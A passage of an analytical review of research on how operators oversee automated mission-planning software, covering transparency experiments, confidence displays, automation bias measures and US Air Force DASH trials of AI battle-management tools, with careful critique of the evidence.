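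Clare (2013), in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, used a computer model to predict how priming would affect performance. The model represented feedback between trust, workload and the operator's interventions. For example, an operator who sees the vehicles perform worse than expected may trust the planner less and intervene more, which changes both the results and the operator's workload. Clare checked the model against three existing data sets, used it to choose changes in design and training, and then tested its predictions with new participants. He reports that its predictions about priming were accurate, which supports the model more strongly than a fit to existing results would. However, the thesis appears to report the same experiment as the 2015 article and so does not independently confirm the 10% gain.

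The 10% figure compares gamers primed to trust the planner less with gamers primed to trust it more. Some of the gap may come from harm done by raising the second group's trust, so the figure does not show how much lower-trust priming would improve on ordinary training. It also does not support making every operator more sceptical, because people who already ignore a planner's prompts, as many did in the 2010 experiment, might need a reason to trust it more.

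## Showing operators why a plan is recommended

Lowering an operator's trust in a planner can make the operator doubt its good plans as well as its bad ones. Showing the operator the reasoning behind a plan, known as transparency, might instead help the operator tell good plans from bad ones. The ranked missile list that Cummings and Guerlain tested included no reasons. Researchers in the United States and Australia have since tested whether seeing the reasons for a recommended plan helps people judge when to accept it.

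### Three layers of explanation

Most of these experiments use the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which US Army researchers published in 2014. Its three levels build on one another. Suppose the software recommends sending a boat instead of a UAV to search a harbour.

- **Level 1, the plan:** the display shows the goal and the proposed action, which is to send the boat because the mission depends on arriving unseen.
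- **Level 2, the reasons:** it adds that the boat is harder to detect and uses less fuel, although it is slower.
- **Level 3, the predicted outcome:** it adds that the boat should arrive in 25 minutes, but that fog may delay it by an unknown amount.

Experimenters interpret level 3 differently, so "high transparency" means different things in the US Army and Australian experiments. The US Army displays included statements of uncertainty, such as the one about fog. The Australian displays showed how the software had calculated the effects of weather and other conditions, but not how uncertain those effects were.

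### Correct acceptance and correct rejection

Like Cummings and Guerlain, the experimenters deliberately include some wrong recommendations. They then measure correct acceptance, the share of right recommendations that people accept, and correct rejection, the share of wrong recommendations that people reject.

Someone who accepts every recommendation has a correct acceptance rate of 100% and a correct rejection rate of 0%. Someone who chooses at random between two plans scores about 50% on both. Overall accuracy can hide this difference. If a fifth of the recommendations are wrong, a person who accepts them all without looking is still right 80% of the time.

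Rejecting a plan is easier in these experiments than in real replanning. Participants usually choose between two plans, one of which is right, so rejecting the wrong plan leaves them with the right one. But a Tomahawk coordinator who rejects a plan may have to build another.

### The US Army experiments

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016), participants commanded a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a top plan and a second plan. Each participant worked at all three levels of transparency. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) used a simulated agent in a similar task, in which participants defended a base.

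*Transparency Improves the Accuracy of Automation Use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports that in both experiments, transparency helped people use the recommendations more accurately without adding time or workload. Participants in both experiments also trusted the more transparent agent more.

Showing uncertainty had mixed effects. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, report that trust did not rise further when the display added uncertainty. *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, which discusses two studies, warns that showing uncertainty may lower trust and usability ratings. In an interface test, *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) found that performance improved when the display showed uncertainty, but usability seemed to fall. These publications come from overlapping teams and may share data. Lower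 trust does not justify hiding uncertainty, since operators should trust a plan less when its outcome is doubtful.

### Choosing between two vehicles

Loft and colleagues at the University of Western Australia have run most of the recent experiments, with advice from Australian defence scientists. Participants, mainly students, choose one of two unmanned vehicles for each mission. They compare the vehicles' scores for time to reach the search area, ease of detection and fuel use. Lower scores are better, and each measure has a weight. Conditions along a vehicle's route, such as rain or traffic, can change its scores.

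The Recommender, a simulated software aid, labeled one vehicle Plan A and the other Plan B. The researchers designed its mistakes in advance. When it recommended the wrong vehicle, it had missed a condition on the route, miscalculated a condition's effect, or both.

The invented values below show how one omission can reverse the choice.

| Quality | Weight | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2, as the Recommender scores it | Vehicle 2, correct score |
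|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to arrive | 45% | 20 | 28 | 28 |
| Ease of detection | 45% | 30 | 25 | 35 |
| Fuel use | 10% | 50 | 40 | 40 |

The Recommender chooses vehicle 2 because it is better on detection and fuel, which together have 55% of the weight. But clear skies on its route add 10 points to its detection score. With that correction, vehicle 1 is better on time and detection, which have 90% of the weight.

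The low-transparency display shows only how heavily the software weighs each quality. The high-transparency display adds bars for the vehicles' scores, a symbol for each condition the software has counted, and the points it has added or subtracted. A green outline marks the better vehicle on each quality. In this example, the detection bar for vehicle 2 would have no weather symbol above it, although the symbol would appear on the map. Participants could find the mistake by comparing the bar with the map, but if they looked only at the green outlines, they would see vehicle 2 marked as better on two of the three qualities.

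### More acceptance, but no more rejection

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft compared these two displays. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, compared a medium display, which showed only the final scores, with one that also showed how the software calculated them. They counted an acceptance as correct only if the participant also correctly judged whether the Recommender's information was accurate. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, ran two more experiments with the low and high displays.

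| Experiment | Participants | Wrong recommendations | Correct acceptance, less → more explanation | Correct rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gegoff and colleagues | 193 | At most 35% or 10%, depending on the group | 88% → 94% | No significant difference |
| Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft | 131 | 25% | 86% → 91% | 72% → 73% |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, experiment 1 | 73 | 20% | 88% → 92% | No significant difference |
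| Tatasciore and colleagues, experiment 2 | 88 | 20% | Higher (p < .001) | No significant difference |

In all four experiments, people given more explanation accepted more of the right plans but did not reject significantly more of the wrong ones. In Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft's experiment, they still accepted about 27% of the wrong plans.

The explanation was still useful. Since a quarter of the recommendations in that experiment were wrong, participants' overall accuracy was about 82.5% with the low display and 86.5% with the high one. They had averaged about 83% in practice missions without the Recommender, so a recommendation with little explanation may not have improved their accuracy at all. The comparison is rough because they did only 20 practice missions and were still learning.

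Researchers often summarise such results with a measure of sensitivity, *d*′, which is how well people distinguish right recommendations from wrong ones. If *A* is the correct acceptance rate and *R* is the correct rejection rate, then

*d*′ = *z*(*A*) − *z*(1 − *R*)

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A second measure, *c*, is the bias towards agreeing, and is more negative when people agree more readily:

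*c* = −½ [*z*(*A*) + *z*(1 − *R*)]

Based on the rates in the table, participants became more sensitive (*d*′ rose from about 1.66 to 1.95) and more inclined to agree (*c* fell from about −0.25 to −0.36). The researchers calculated both measures for each person before averaging, which gives somewhat different figures but the same pattern.

If only sensitivity had changed, with *d*′ at 1.95 and *c* still at −0.25, the formulas suggest that people would have rejected about 77% of the wrong plans instead of 73%. On this reading, the explanation helped people recognise wrong plans, but their greater readiness to agree cancelled most of the gain. The data also fit a simpler account, in which the explanation helped people confirm right plans but not find mistakes. A rise in *d*′ is consistent with both accounts, because accepting more right plans can raise *d*′ on its own.

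Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six experiments from the laboratory, including two of their own. More explanation led to higher correct acceptance, higher sensitivity, faster correct decisions, lower perceived workload and greater trust. But it also increased the bias towards agreeing and did not improve correct rejection.

The pooled analysis probably makes the effect of transparency look more consistent than it is. According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues found in 2021 that transparency lowered both correct rejection and sensitivity when people managed several unmanned vehicles. The pooled analysis evidently leaves that experiment out, because sensitivity rose in all four earlier experiments it includes. The omission may be justified, since the analysis covers only experiments with closely similar versions of the vehicle task. But Loft was also an author of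 the Bhaskara study, so the unfavourable result did not come from a rival laboratory.

A broader meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues (2023) also found that people depended more on automation when it was transparent. *Transparent Systems, Opaque Results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports that the meta-analysis found a large benefit to accuracy and a medium benefit to speed. As in the vehicle experiments, average accuracy can rise without people catching more of the software's mistakes.

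### When the software reports its own confidence

The software can also show how likely its recommendation is to be right. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft labelled each recommendation "highly confident" or "somewhat confident" for about half of their participants. Participants knew from training that these labels meant the recommendation was 90% or 60% likely to be right.

The confidence labels did not improve overall performance, though people clearly used them. When the software was somewhat confident, people rejected 74% of wrong plans and accepted 87% of right ones. When it was highly confident, they rejected only 64% of wrong plans and accepted 91% of right ones. The labels changed how readily people agreed with the software but did not make them better at telling right plans from wrong ones, whichever display they had.

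For the highly confident recommendations, checking did not even pay. Accepting 91% of the right plans and rejecting 64% of the wrong ones gives an overall accuracy of

0.9 × 0.91 + 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.883

or about 88%, while accepting every recommendation would have given 90%. For the somewhat confident recommendations, people reached about 82%, compared with 60% for accepting everything. Ratifying a plan can therefore be sensible when the software is usually right and its mistakes are not especially costly.

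An earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter found that confidence information made pilots less prone to automation bias when ice formed on the aircraft. Those pilots could do well by rejecting all low-confidence advice, which was right only 25% of the time, but this would have been a mistake in the vehicle task, where such advice was right 60% of the time. Pharmer and colleagues also found no benefit from confidence estimates in a ship-collision task. Their finding makes the Australian result more convincing because it came from a different laboratory and a different kind of decision.

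### Reliable software and unreliable software

Gegoff and colleagues gave one group a Recommender that was right 65% of the time and another group one that was right 90% of the time. The instructions described the software as "reasonably" reliable to the first group and "highly" reliable to the second.

People using the medium display correctly accepted fewer recommendations when the software was less reliable, but reliability made no significant difference with the full display. Participants who could see how the software had reached a score could apparently recognise a sound recommendation even when the software often failed.

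Even with the full display, people trusted the more reliable software too much. They rejected only 65% of its wrong plans, compared with 76% of the wrong plans from the less reliable software. The rate for the more reliable software was 67% with the medium display, so showing the calculation barely changed how many of its mistakes people caught.

The fall from 76% to 65% is less certain than the gain in correct acceptance. The reported p-value of .02 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about .04. The effect of reliability on correct rejection also did not differ significantly between the two displays (p = .12). In 120 missions, people with the 90% reliable software saw at most 12 recommendations with any kind of error, so each person's rejection rate is based on very few decisions. A navy would want software at least that reliable, and its operators would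 have even fewer mistakes to learn from.

### Time pressure and the cost of reading an explanation

In *Can Increased Automation Transparency Mitigate the Effects of Time Pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft tested whether an explanation could protect people from the effects of a short deadline. They reported that it did not offset the loss of accuracy under high time pressure. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, participants did a second task at the same time, and transparency did not offset the added workload either.

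Transparency still improved accuracy in the time-pressure experiment overall, mainly because operators accepted correct recommendations more often. An operator in a hurry may therefore do better with an explanation, but a navy cannot use explanations to justify shorter deadlines.

An explanation can save time when it replaces work the operator would otherwise have to do. Gegoff and colleagues found that correct decisions took an average of 13.5 seconds with the full display and 18 seconds with the medium one. People who could see the calculation did not have to reconstruct it. The researchers also credit their use of symbols and bars. Other studies had often used text, and one had found slower decisions.

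In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025), people who had no explanation took an average of 14.2 seconds to make a correct decision, compared with 15.7 seconds for people with the full display and 19.9 for those with the medium one. The full display therefore saved time only relative to the partial explanation in the medium display. Even these simple choices between two vehicles took about as long as the fifteen seconds that Patriot crews had to veto a launch.

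### Reasons without a recommendation

People might examine the software's analysis more closely if it didn't tell them what to choose. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* describes an experiment that tested this idea, in which 142 students each did 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. Most saw the medium or full display in both halves. The recommendations were wrong 17.5% of the time.

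After each choice, people who were given an explanation had to state whether its information was accurate. They were right 94% of the time without a recommendation and 93% of the time with one (p = .04), so recommendations reduced scrutiny very slightly. But they also raised the accuracy of the choices from 85% to 89%. In this task, withholding the recommendation would have made choices less accurate by more than it improved scrutiny.

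The added information significantly improved people's choices only when it came with a recommendation, although the difference between its effects with and without a recommendation was not significant. People without a recommendation also rated their workload higher when they had the extra information. An explanation seems to help most when the operator can use it to check a specific proposal.

### Letting operators choose when to see the reasons

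Tatasciore and colleagues expected people to pay more attention to an explanation they had asked for. In part of each experiment, they let participants choose between the low and high displays. Participants chose the high display on 39% of missions in one experiment and 43% in the other, even though choosing it caused no delay. About a sixth of the participants in the first experiment and nearly a quarter in the second never chose it.

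In the first experiment, people tended to ask for more explanation on missions they considered difficult, which is sensible. But having the choice did not make them more accurate than having either display all the time. If the software leaves something out that would have made a mission look harder, the operator may also fail to ask.

Practice may matter more than choice. In the first of three blocks of missions in the second experiment, people using the high display were no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones than people using the low display, but they were better in the last block. Different people used each display, so this comparison is less reliable than one that follows the same people. Still, it suggests that a short trial can underestimate how much an explanation would help operators who use it for months.

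Operators may also check advice more often when the stakes are higher. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) varied the consequences of a wrong decision. Tatasciore and colleagues, evidently describing this experiment, report that people checked advice more often and rejected more wrong plans when mistakes on high-risk missions cost them more of their bonus. Tatasciore and colleagues found no such effect when they used the same kind of bonus in their own first experiment, so the benefit is uncertain.

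### When the explanation leaves out the same thing

People can find an omission in an explanation when another display shows what is missing. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, about a third of the missions contained inaccurate information. Participants with recommendations were right 93% of the time about whether a mission's information was accurate. Even if all their errors were missed inaccuracies, they noticed at least three-quarters of the inaccuracies on average. The experimenters had told them to look for such faults and gave them feedback after every mission, which an operator in combat would not have.

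The map and a list of alerts always showed the conditions on each route, including any the Recommender had missed, so participants had everything they needed to correct the plan. The experiments tested whether they would compare two displays, not whether they could find an omission that both displays shared.

A planner and its displays often draw on the same data. If nobody has entered a report that a boat's engine is failing, the plan, the map and the explanation will all agree. More detail about the calculation would not reveal the problem and might even make the plan more convincing, since every figure the operator could check would be correct.

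A list of the factors the planner considers might help an operator who had heard about the engine's condition, because that factor would be missing from the list. This kind of explanation describes the software's limits rather than the reasons for one plan, so an operator could learn it before the mission instead of reading it under time pressure.

Pharmer and colleagues tested a similar idea with 72 students who steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions. Before starting, the students learned that the software's advice accounted for safety, efficiency and the rules for passing other ships. They followed the advice more often than people in an earlier study had, and avoided collisions by a safer margin.

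That comparison does not isolate the effect of the explanation, because the researchers had also changed the software. The earlier version did not consider the passing rules, so people may have followed the new advice more often because it agreed with rules they already knew. The experiment also did not test whether students noticed a danger outside the three factors. Cummings and Guerlain's retargeting experiment came closer to testing this with its intelligence warnings, but its display did not list the factors behind the ranking.

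## Tests with military crews and current planning software

Most participants in the explanation experiments were students who chose between two simulated vehicles and had little else to do. Military crews know more about the work, but they often have to plan while flying an aircraft or following a battle. In more recent trials, military pilots and air battle managers, who direct aircraft in combat, used software that drafts much or all of a plan.

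### Sharing unmanned systems from a helicopter

In *Experimental Evaluation of Mission-Planning Support in Multi-User Manned-Unmanned Teaming Applications*, Roth and Schulte studied what happens when several users share unmanned systems. A primary user controls the systems, and secondary users can ask to use one. The systems already have tasks, so each request forces the primary user to replan. Roth and Schulte built a planning agent that finds ways to fit a request into the mission plan, evaluates them and can present them to the primary user.

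If a second helicopter asks for a view of its landing site, the agent might propose diverting a UAV from the route ahead for six minutes or making the helicopter wait until a UAV is due to pass the site. The primary user then has to decide whether the help is worth a gap in surveillance of the route.

Roth and Schulte installed the agent in a helicopter research simulator, where military pilots used it at different levels of automation. A higher level improved performance but reduced situation awareness. This result fits Cummings and Guerlain's earlier argument, based on their decision ladder, that operators lose knowledge when a computer compares the options for them.

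The abstract gives the direction of the two effects but not their size, so readers can't tell whether the gain was worth the loss. The harm may also appear later than the benefit. If a pilot accepts a good proposal without noticing that it leaves a gap in the watch on the route, the gap does no harm until an enemy appears there or another request arrives.

### The Air Force's planning sprints

In 2025 the US Air Force began a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Teams of programmers, mostly from private companies, get about two weeks to write planning tools, and air battle managers try them in simulated combat in Las Vegas. The 2025 trials covered three planning steps one at a time, and a trial in May 2026, called MASH, combined them.

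| Trial | What the software drafted | Reported speed | Reported validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Possible actions towards a target or other unit | Crews with the tools decided seven times as fast | Three times as many valid solutions; errors on a par with people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choice of aircraft and weapon for each target | 10 options in about 8 seconds, against 3 in 16 minutes | Accuracy on a par with people's; 70% valid in one case |
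| DASH 3, September 2025 | Courses of action, including supporting aircraft and timing | Under 1 minute, against about 19 minutes | 97% for the best tool, 48% for people |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three steps in sequence | Five or six tasks in the time of one, by one officer's account | No figure |
| DASH, July 2026 | Actions and courses of action | No figure | No figure |

Most of these figures come from press releases and officers' remarks to reporters, which omit the number of participants in each comparison and any measure of uncertainty. They also give few details about the software. According to Ekonomim's *Savaş alanında kararları yapay zeka mı verecek?*, a Turkish news report, the tools included large language models and other machine learning. If so, they differed from the fixed procedures in the older experiments, but the report does not specify which methods produced which results.

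In the first trial described in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), battle managers worked through a scenario with their existing tools and then faced similar scenarios with the new software. Everyone evidently worked in that order, so practice probably accounts for some of the improvement, though it is unlikely that practice alone made people seven times as fast.

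Accounts of DASH 1 differ on whether people or software did the extra work. The officer leading the trial told Henley that the software responded to more than twice as many dilemmas as people working alone. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* instead describes people addressing twice as many dilemmas with the software's help. The difference would matter to a commander because software can respond to a problem that nobody on the crew has looked at.

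The second trial has the same ambiguity on a larger scale. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the trial's final demonstrations compared people working alone with people using the software, but the published figures mostly describe the software's output. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No crew could review that many, so the order in which the tools presented them would matter a lot. According to Collins's *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (2026), the tools ranked their recommendations by the situation and the commander's intent.

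Even the size of the software's speed advantage is uncertain. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team running the trials, gave times of eight seconds for the software and 16 minutes for the crews in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). By those figures, the software finished 120 times as fast and produced options 400 times as fast. Collins quotes an initial estimate of 16 times as fast. The estimates may measure different things, such as the time to the first option or the time until a crew chose one.

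Claude also said some of the options would not have worked. His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. The weapon suited the target, but the software had not accounted for the cloud. The ranking in Cummings and Guerlain's retargeting test failed in the same way because it did not factor in an intelligence warning. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left programmers too little time to include every factor and check the results.

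### Why the best tool scored 97% and people scored 48%

DASH 3 produced the largest reported difference in quality between courses of action from software and those from people. Personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain took part, with software from six companies and one military team. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's courses of action were "viable" and tactically valid, compared with 48% of those that people wrote.

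The 48% does not measure how well battle managers do their usual work. The trials' director, Colonel John Ohlund, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put people under stress. Most participants had trained for air operations. The participants had an hour for problems that included protecting a drifting Navy vessel and investigating a strange electromagnetic signal. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare capabilities.

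People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including tables of missiles and jammers with their chances of success. People often forgot or misremembered it under pressure. The software retained it, and the company behind the best tool had also reworked the spreadsheets and text so that its program could use them. Much of the gap between people and software may therefore reflect access to information rather than planning skill. A third group with a searchable version of the reworked data but no planning software would have shown how much.

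The comparison also sets the best tool against typical human performance. If seven tools each produced valid options 85% of the time and judges assessed 30 options from each, the highest score would average about 93% by chance alone. The release doesn't give the other tools' scores or the number of options judged, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 97% comes from choosing the highest-scoring tool. This effect could hardly explain the whole gap between 97% and 48%.

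Another reason for caution is that the simulation could not fully include weather, so staff announced events such as airfield closures and delays by hand. DASH 3 was therefore a limited test of whether programmers had fixed the kind of mistake Claude described after DASH 2. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output, but a plan without invented facts can still fail to account for clouds over the target.

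It is also unclear who decided what counted as valid. Breaking Defense says only that the Air Force evaluated the options, and the release does not name the judges or say whether they knew which options came from software. Henley's *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation* reports that in a forerunner in September 2024, members of the team running the experiment considered the tools' speed, correctness, completeness and user experience. If the same team judged DASH 3, it was assessing a project it was also promoting. Independent judges who did not know where each plan came from would make the 97% much more convincing.

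### Checking and repairing the options

The software's eight seconds do not include the time a person needs to review its options. If an operator spent a minute on each of ten options, the whole process would take just over ten minutes, compared with 16 minutes for a crew to write three. Operators could save more time by stopping at the first valid option. When 70% of options are valid and the order is random, an operator who recognises a valid option on sight needs to check an average of 1/0.7, or about 1.4.

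Real operators make mistakes in checking. Let *q* be the proportion of options that are valid, and let *A* and *R* again be the rates of correct acceptance and correct rejection. The proportion of accepted options that are invalid is then

(1 − *q*)(1 − *R*) / [(1 − *q*)(1 − *R*) + *qA*]

The students with the fuller explanation in Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft's experiment had an *A* of .91 and an *R* of .73. At those rates, about 11% of accepted plans would be invalid if 70% of the options were valid, and just under 1% if 97% were valid. These results are only illustrations, because battle managers might check better than students, and mistakes can go unnoticed in many more parts of a course of action than of a choice between two vehicles. Still, improving the drafts can matter more than improving the checks. With 70% valid options, raising *R* from .73 to .90 would still leave about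 4.5% of accepted plans invalid.

Operators may also repair an option instead of accepting or rejecting it. Claude expected people to add what was missing from some plans, and a US officer in DASH 3 told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew something to build from. This is compatible with the 97% figure, since a plan can be valid and still need work. But the accounts of the trials do not cover how often operators changed an option, what they changed or whether the result was better.

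The Air Force may already have some of this evidence. According to a Department of War release, the service's human-performance researchers collected data on operators' performance, workload and teamwork during DASH 2. The release includes no workload figures and no information on whether the researchers kept the software's drafts to compare with the final plans.

The published results also don't show how much of the decision would stay with crews in practice. The commander of the squadron that hosts the trials told SIGNAL Media that a human will always make the final decision. In the 2024 forerunner, however, another officer welcomed that some teams had written software that "made the decision for the human". He may have meant that the software recommended a decision for a person to approve.

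### Three planners in a row

In the May 2026 trial, three software tools ran in sequence. The first recommended actions against a target, the second ranked the weapons or other means for each action, and the third added the supporting forces to make a complete course of action. Different companies supplied the tools, and the Air Force Research Laboratory wrote a program to pass data between the tools.

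Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, reports that operators acted as "expert evaluators", looking for faults in the software's logic while the programmers sat directly behind them, ready to make changes. This is a sensible way to improve software, but it makes performance harder to measure, because both the tools and the people using them changed during the trial.

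Captain Adam Sochia said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and that with the tool they completed five or six. This is encouraging evidence about speed, but it comes from one team that had also gained a week's practice, and it does not show how many of the extra plans were sound. In July, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way and that early trends matched the previous trials (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

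A chain of tools can be less accurate than any single tool in it. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the whole chain is right 0.9³, or about 73%, of the time. The operator may also have trouble noticing an early mistake. If the first tool never proposes jamming a radar, the second and third will produce plans for bombing it, and each plan may look reasonable. Letting operators inspect and edit the list after each step would give them a chance to restore the missing action, but it would use up some of the time saved.

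In a later trial, in July 2026, a Space Force officer led a crew that included Air Force battle managers. The software had to recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action, according to a caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that researchers collected workload data and said the data supported the view that air and space crews face similar demands. The article gives no results for speed, validity or workload.

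Ohlund said none of the DASH 3 tools was ready for operational use. He also told Breaking Defense that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. The other steps could still delay a plan for hours, even if drafting it takes only a minute.

### A fighter pilot choosing between two plans

Designers are working out how crews would use such planners in the air. In *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams*, Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich (2026) propose a cockpit display for a fighter pilot in charge of several UAVs. The three work at the German Aerospace Center. They developed the design with fighter pilots' help but have yet to evaluate it with pilots.

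The planning software would gather information and calculate plans for all the aircraft. The pilot would set objectives and priorities, supervise the UAVs, choose between alternative plans and adapt one if necessary. In one example, eight UAVs are about to attack an airfield when a surface-to-air missile system appears near the runway. The current plan turns red on the display, and the software offers plans A and B. The pilot sees both on the map and can compare which aircraft attacks each target and when.

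A pilot flying a fighter cannot study every detail, so the display arranges information in layers:

1. The expected success of the whole mission
2. How well the plan meets the objectives, and how much risk it carries
3. The causes, such as poor timing, wasted resources or danger to the UAVs
4. The performance of the aircraft and weapons
5. The condition of individual parts, such as engines and hydraulics

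The display always shows the first three layers and uses coloured icons for the third. Grey means no problem, yellow a moderate problem and red a serious one. Pilots can open the lower layers when they have time.

The design would rate roughly (−1, −1, 2) in HACT. The software prompts the pilot to replan and drafts most of the new plan, and the pilot makes the final decision. The design has the same generator level as the graphical display on which Navy personnel did worst when they assigned missiles, but it keeps available the underlying data that the Navy display hid. A test of the German design could show whether access to these data removes the disadvantage, as long as the researchers record how often pilots open them.

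The single success figure needs particular care. In one example, a plan meets 60% of the objectives, carries 80% risk and has an expected success rate of 40%. Ernst and colleagues say that the two lower figures add up to the top one but do not give the formula. The numbers fit an equal average of the objectives met and the risk avoided:

(60 + (100 − 80)) / 2 = 40

If the display works this way, a bold plan that meets 90% of the objectives at 50% risk and a cautious plan that meets 60% at 20% risk would both score 70%. Ernst and colleagues most want a pilot to decide in such cases, because the right choice depends on how many aircraft losses the mission justifies. The second layer shows the difference between the plans, but a pilot in a hurry might look only at the first. The weights used to calculate the score also reflect a preference about risk, so the pilot or a commander should be able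 to set them.

Earlier studies of this style of display found that airline and drone pilots could accurately identify abnormal system states. This supports using coloured icons to help operators notice that a plan has gone wrong, but the studies do not show that the display would help them choose between two plans.

### Planning a day's air missions

The largest replanning problem in the recent literature involves hundreds of targets. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines the 72-hour process the US military uses to plan each day's air missions. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of its two authors saw General Tommy Franks repeatedly frustrated that a couple of dozen existing targets had to wait three or four days after becoming urgent. Commanders can use a faster procedure for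 unexpected targets, but they hold back only a few aircraft for it.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose a decision-support system that would give software a different share of each stage.

| Stage | Hours before missions begin | Proposed role for the software |
|---|---|---|
| Setting objectives | 72–60 | Not covered |
| Developing and ranking targets | 60–36 | Keep one current set of data for all commands, and produce slides and lists from it |
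| Matching weapons and aircraft to targets | 48–18, together with the next stage | Gather data on weapons, aircraft, crews and refuelling, while people use their judgement to plan the missions |
| Allocating aircraft across missions | 48–18, together with the previous stage | Schedule them with methods like those of parcel-delivery companies |
| Writing the orders | 18–12 | Draft the orders in the required formats, with separate versions for partner nations |

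The division makes sense given the missile-assignment studies. Scheduling many aircraft under fixed constraints resembles the task in which the Naval Postgraduate School's planner beat unaided coordinators, and writing orders involves much tedious detail. Matching a weapon to a target takes more judgement, as the example of the infrared weapon in the clouds shows. But the stages affect one another. If the scheduler finds too few tankers, someone may have to choose another aircraft or drop a target, so people would need a way to send the plan back a stage.

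This system does not exist, and the report offers no test of it. The report bases its case partly on the Maven Smart System, software that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps uses for targeting. In 2022, 20 people used Maven to do work that had required 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison is striking evidence of a saving in staff, but almost two decades separate the two operations, so other technology and procedures may have contributed. The comparison also doesn't measure the quality of the decisions.

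Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect getting access to data to be harder than writing the software. Individual units keep much of the necessary information in their own spreadsheets and slides. If the planning software cannot read a squadron's spreadsheet showing that half its crews need rest, it will schedule missions that the squadron cannot fly. The best tool in DASH 3 avoided such problems because its developers had prepared all the data beforehand. In a war, somebody would have to keep those data up to date as the plan changed.
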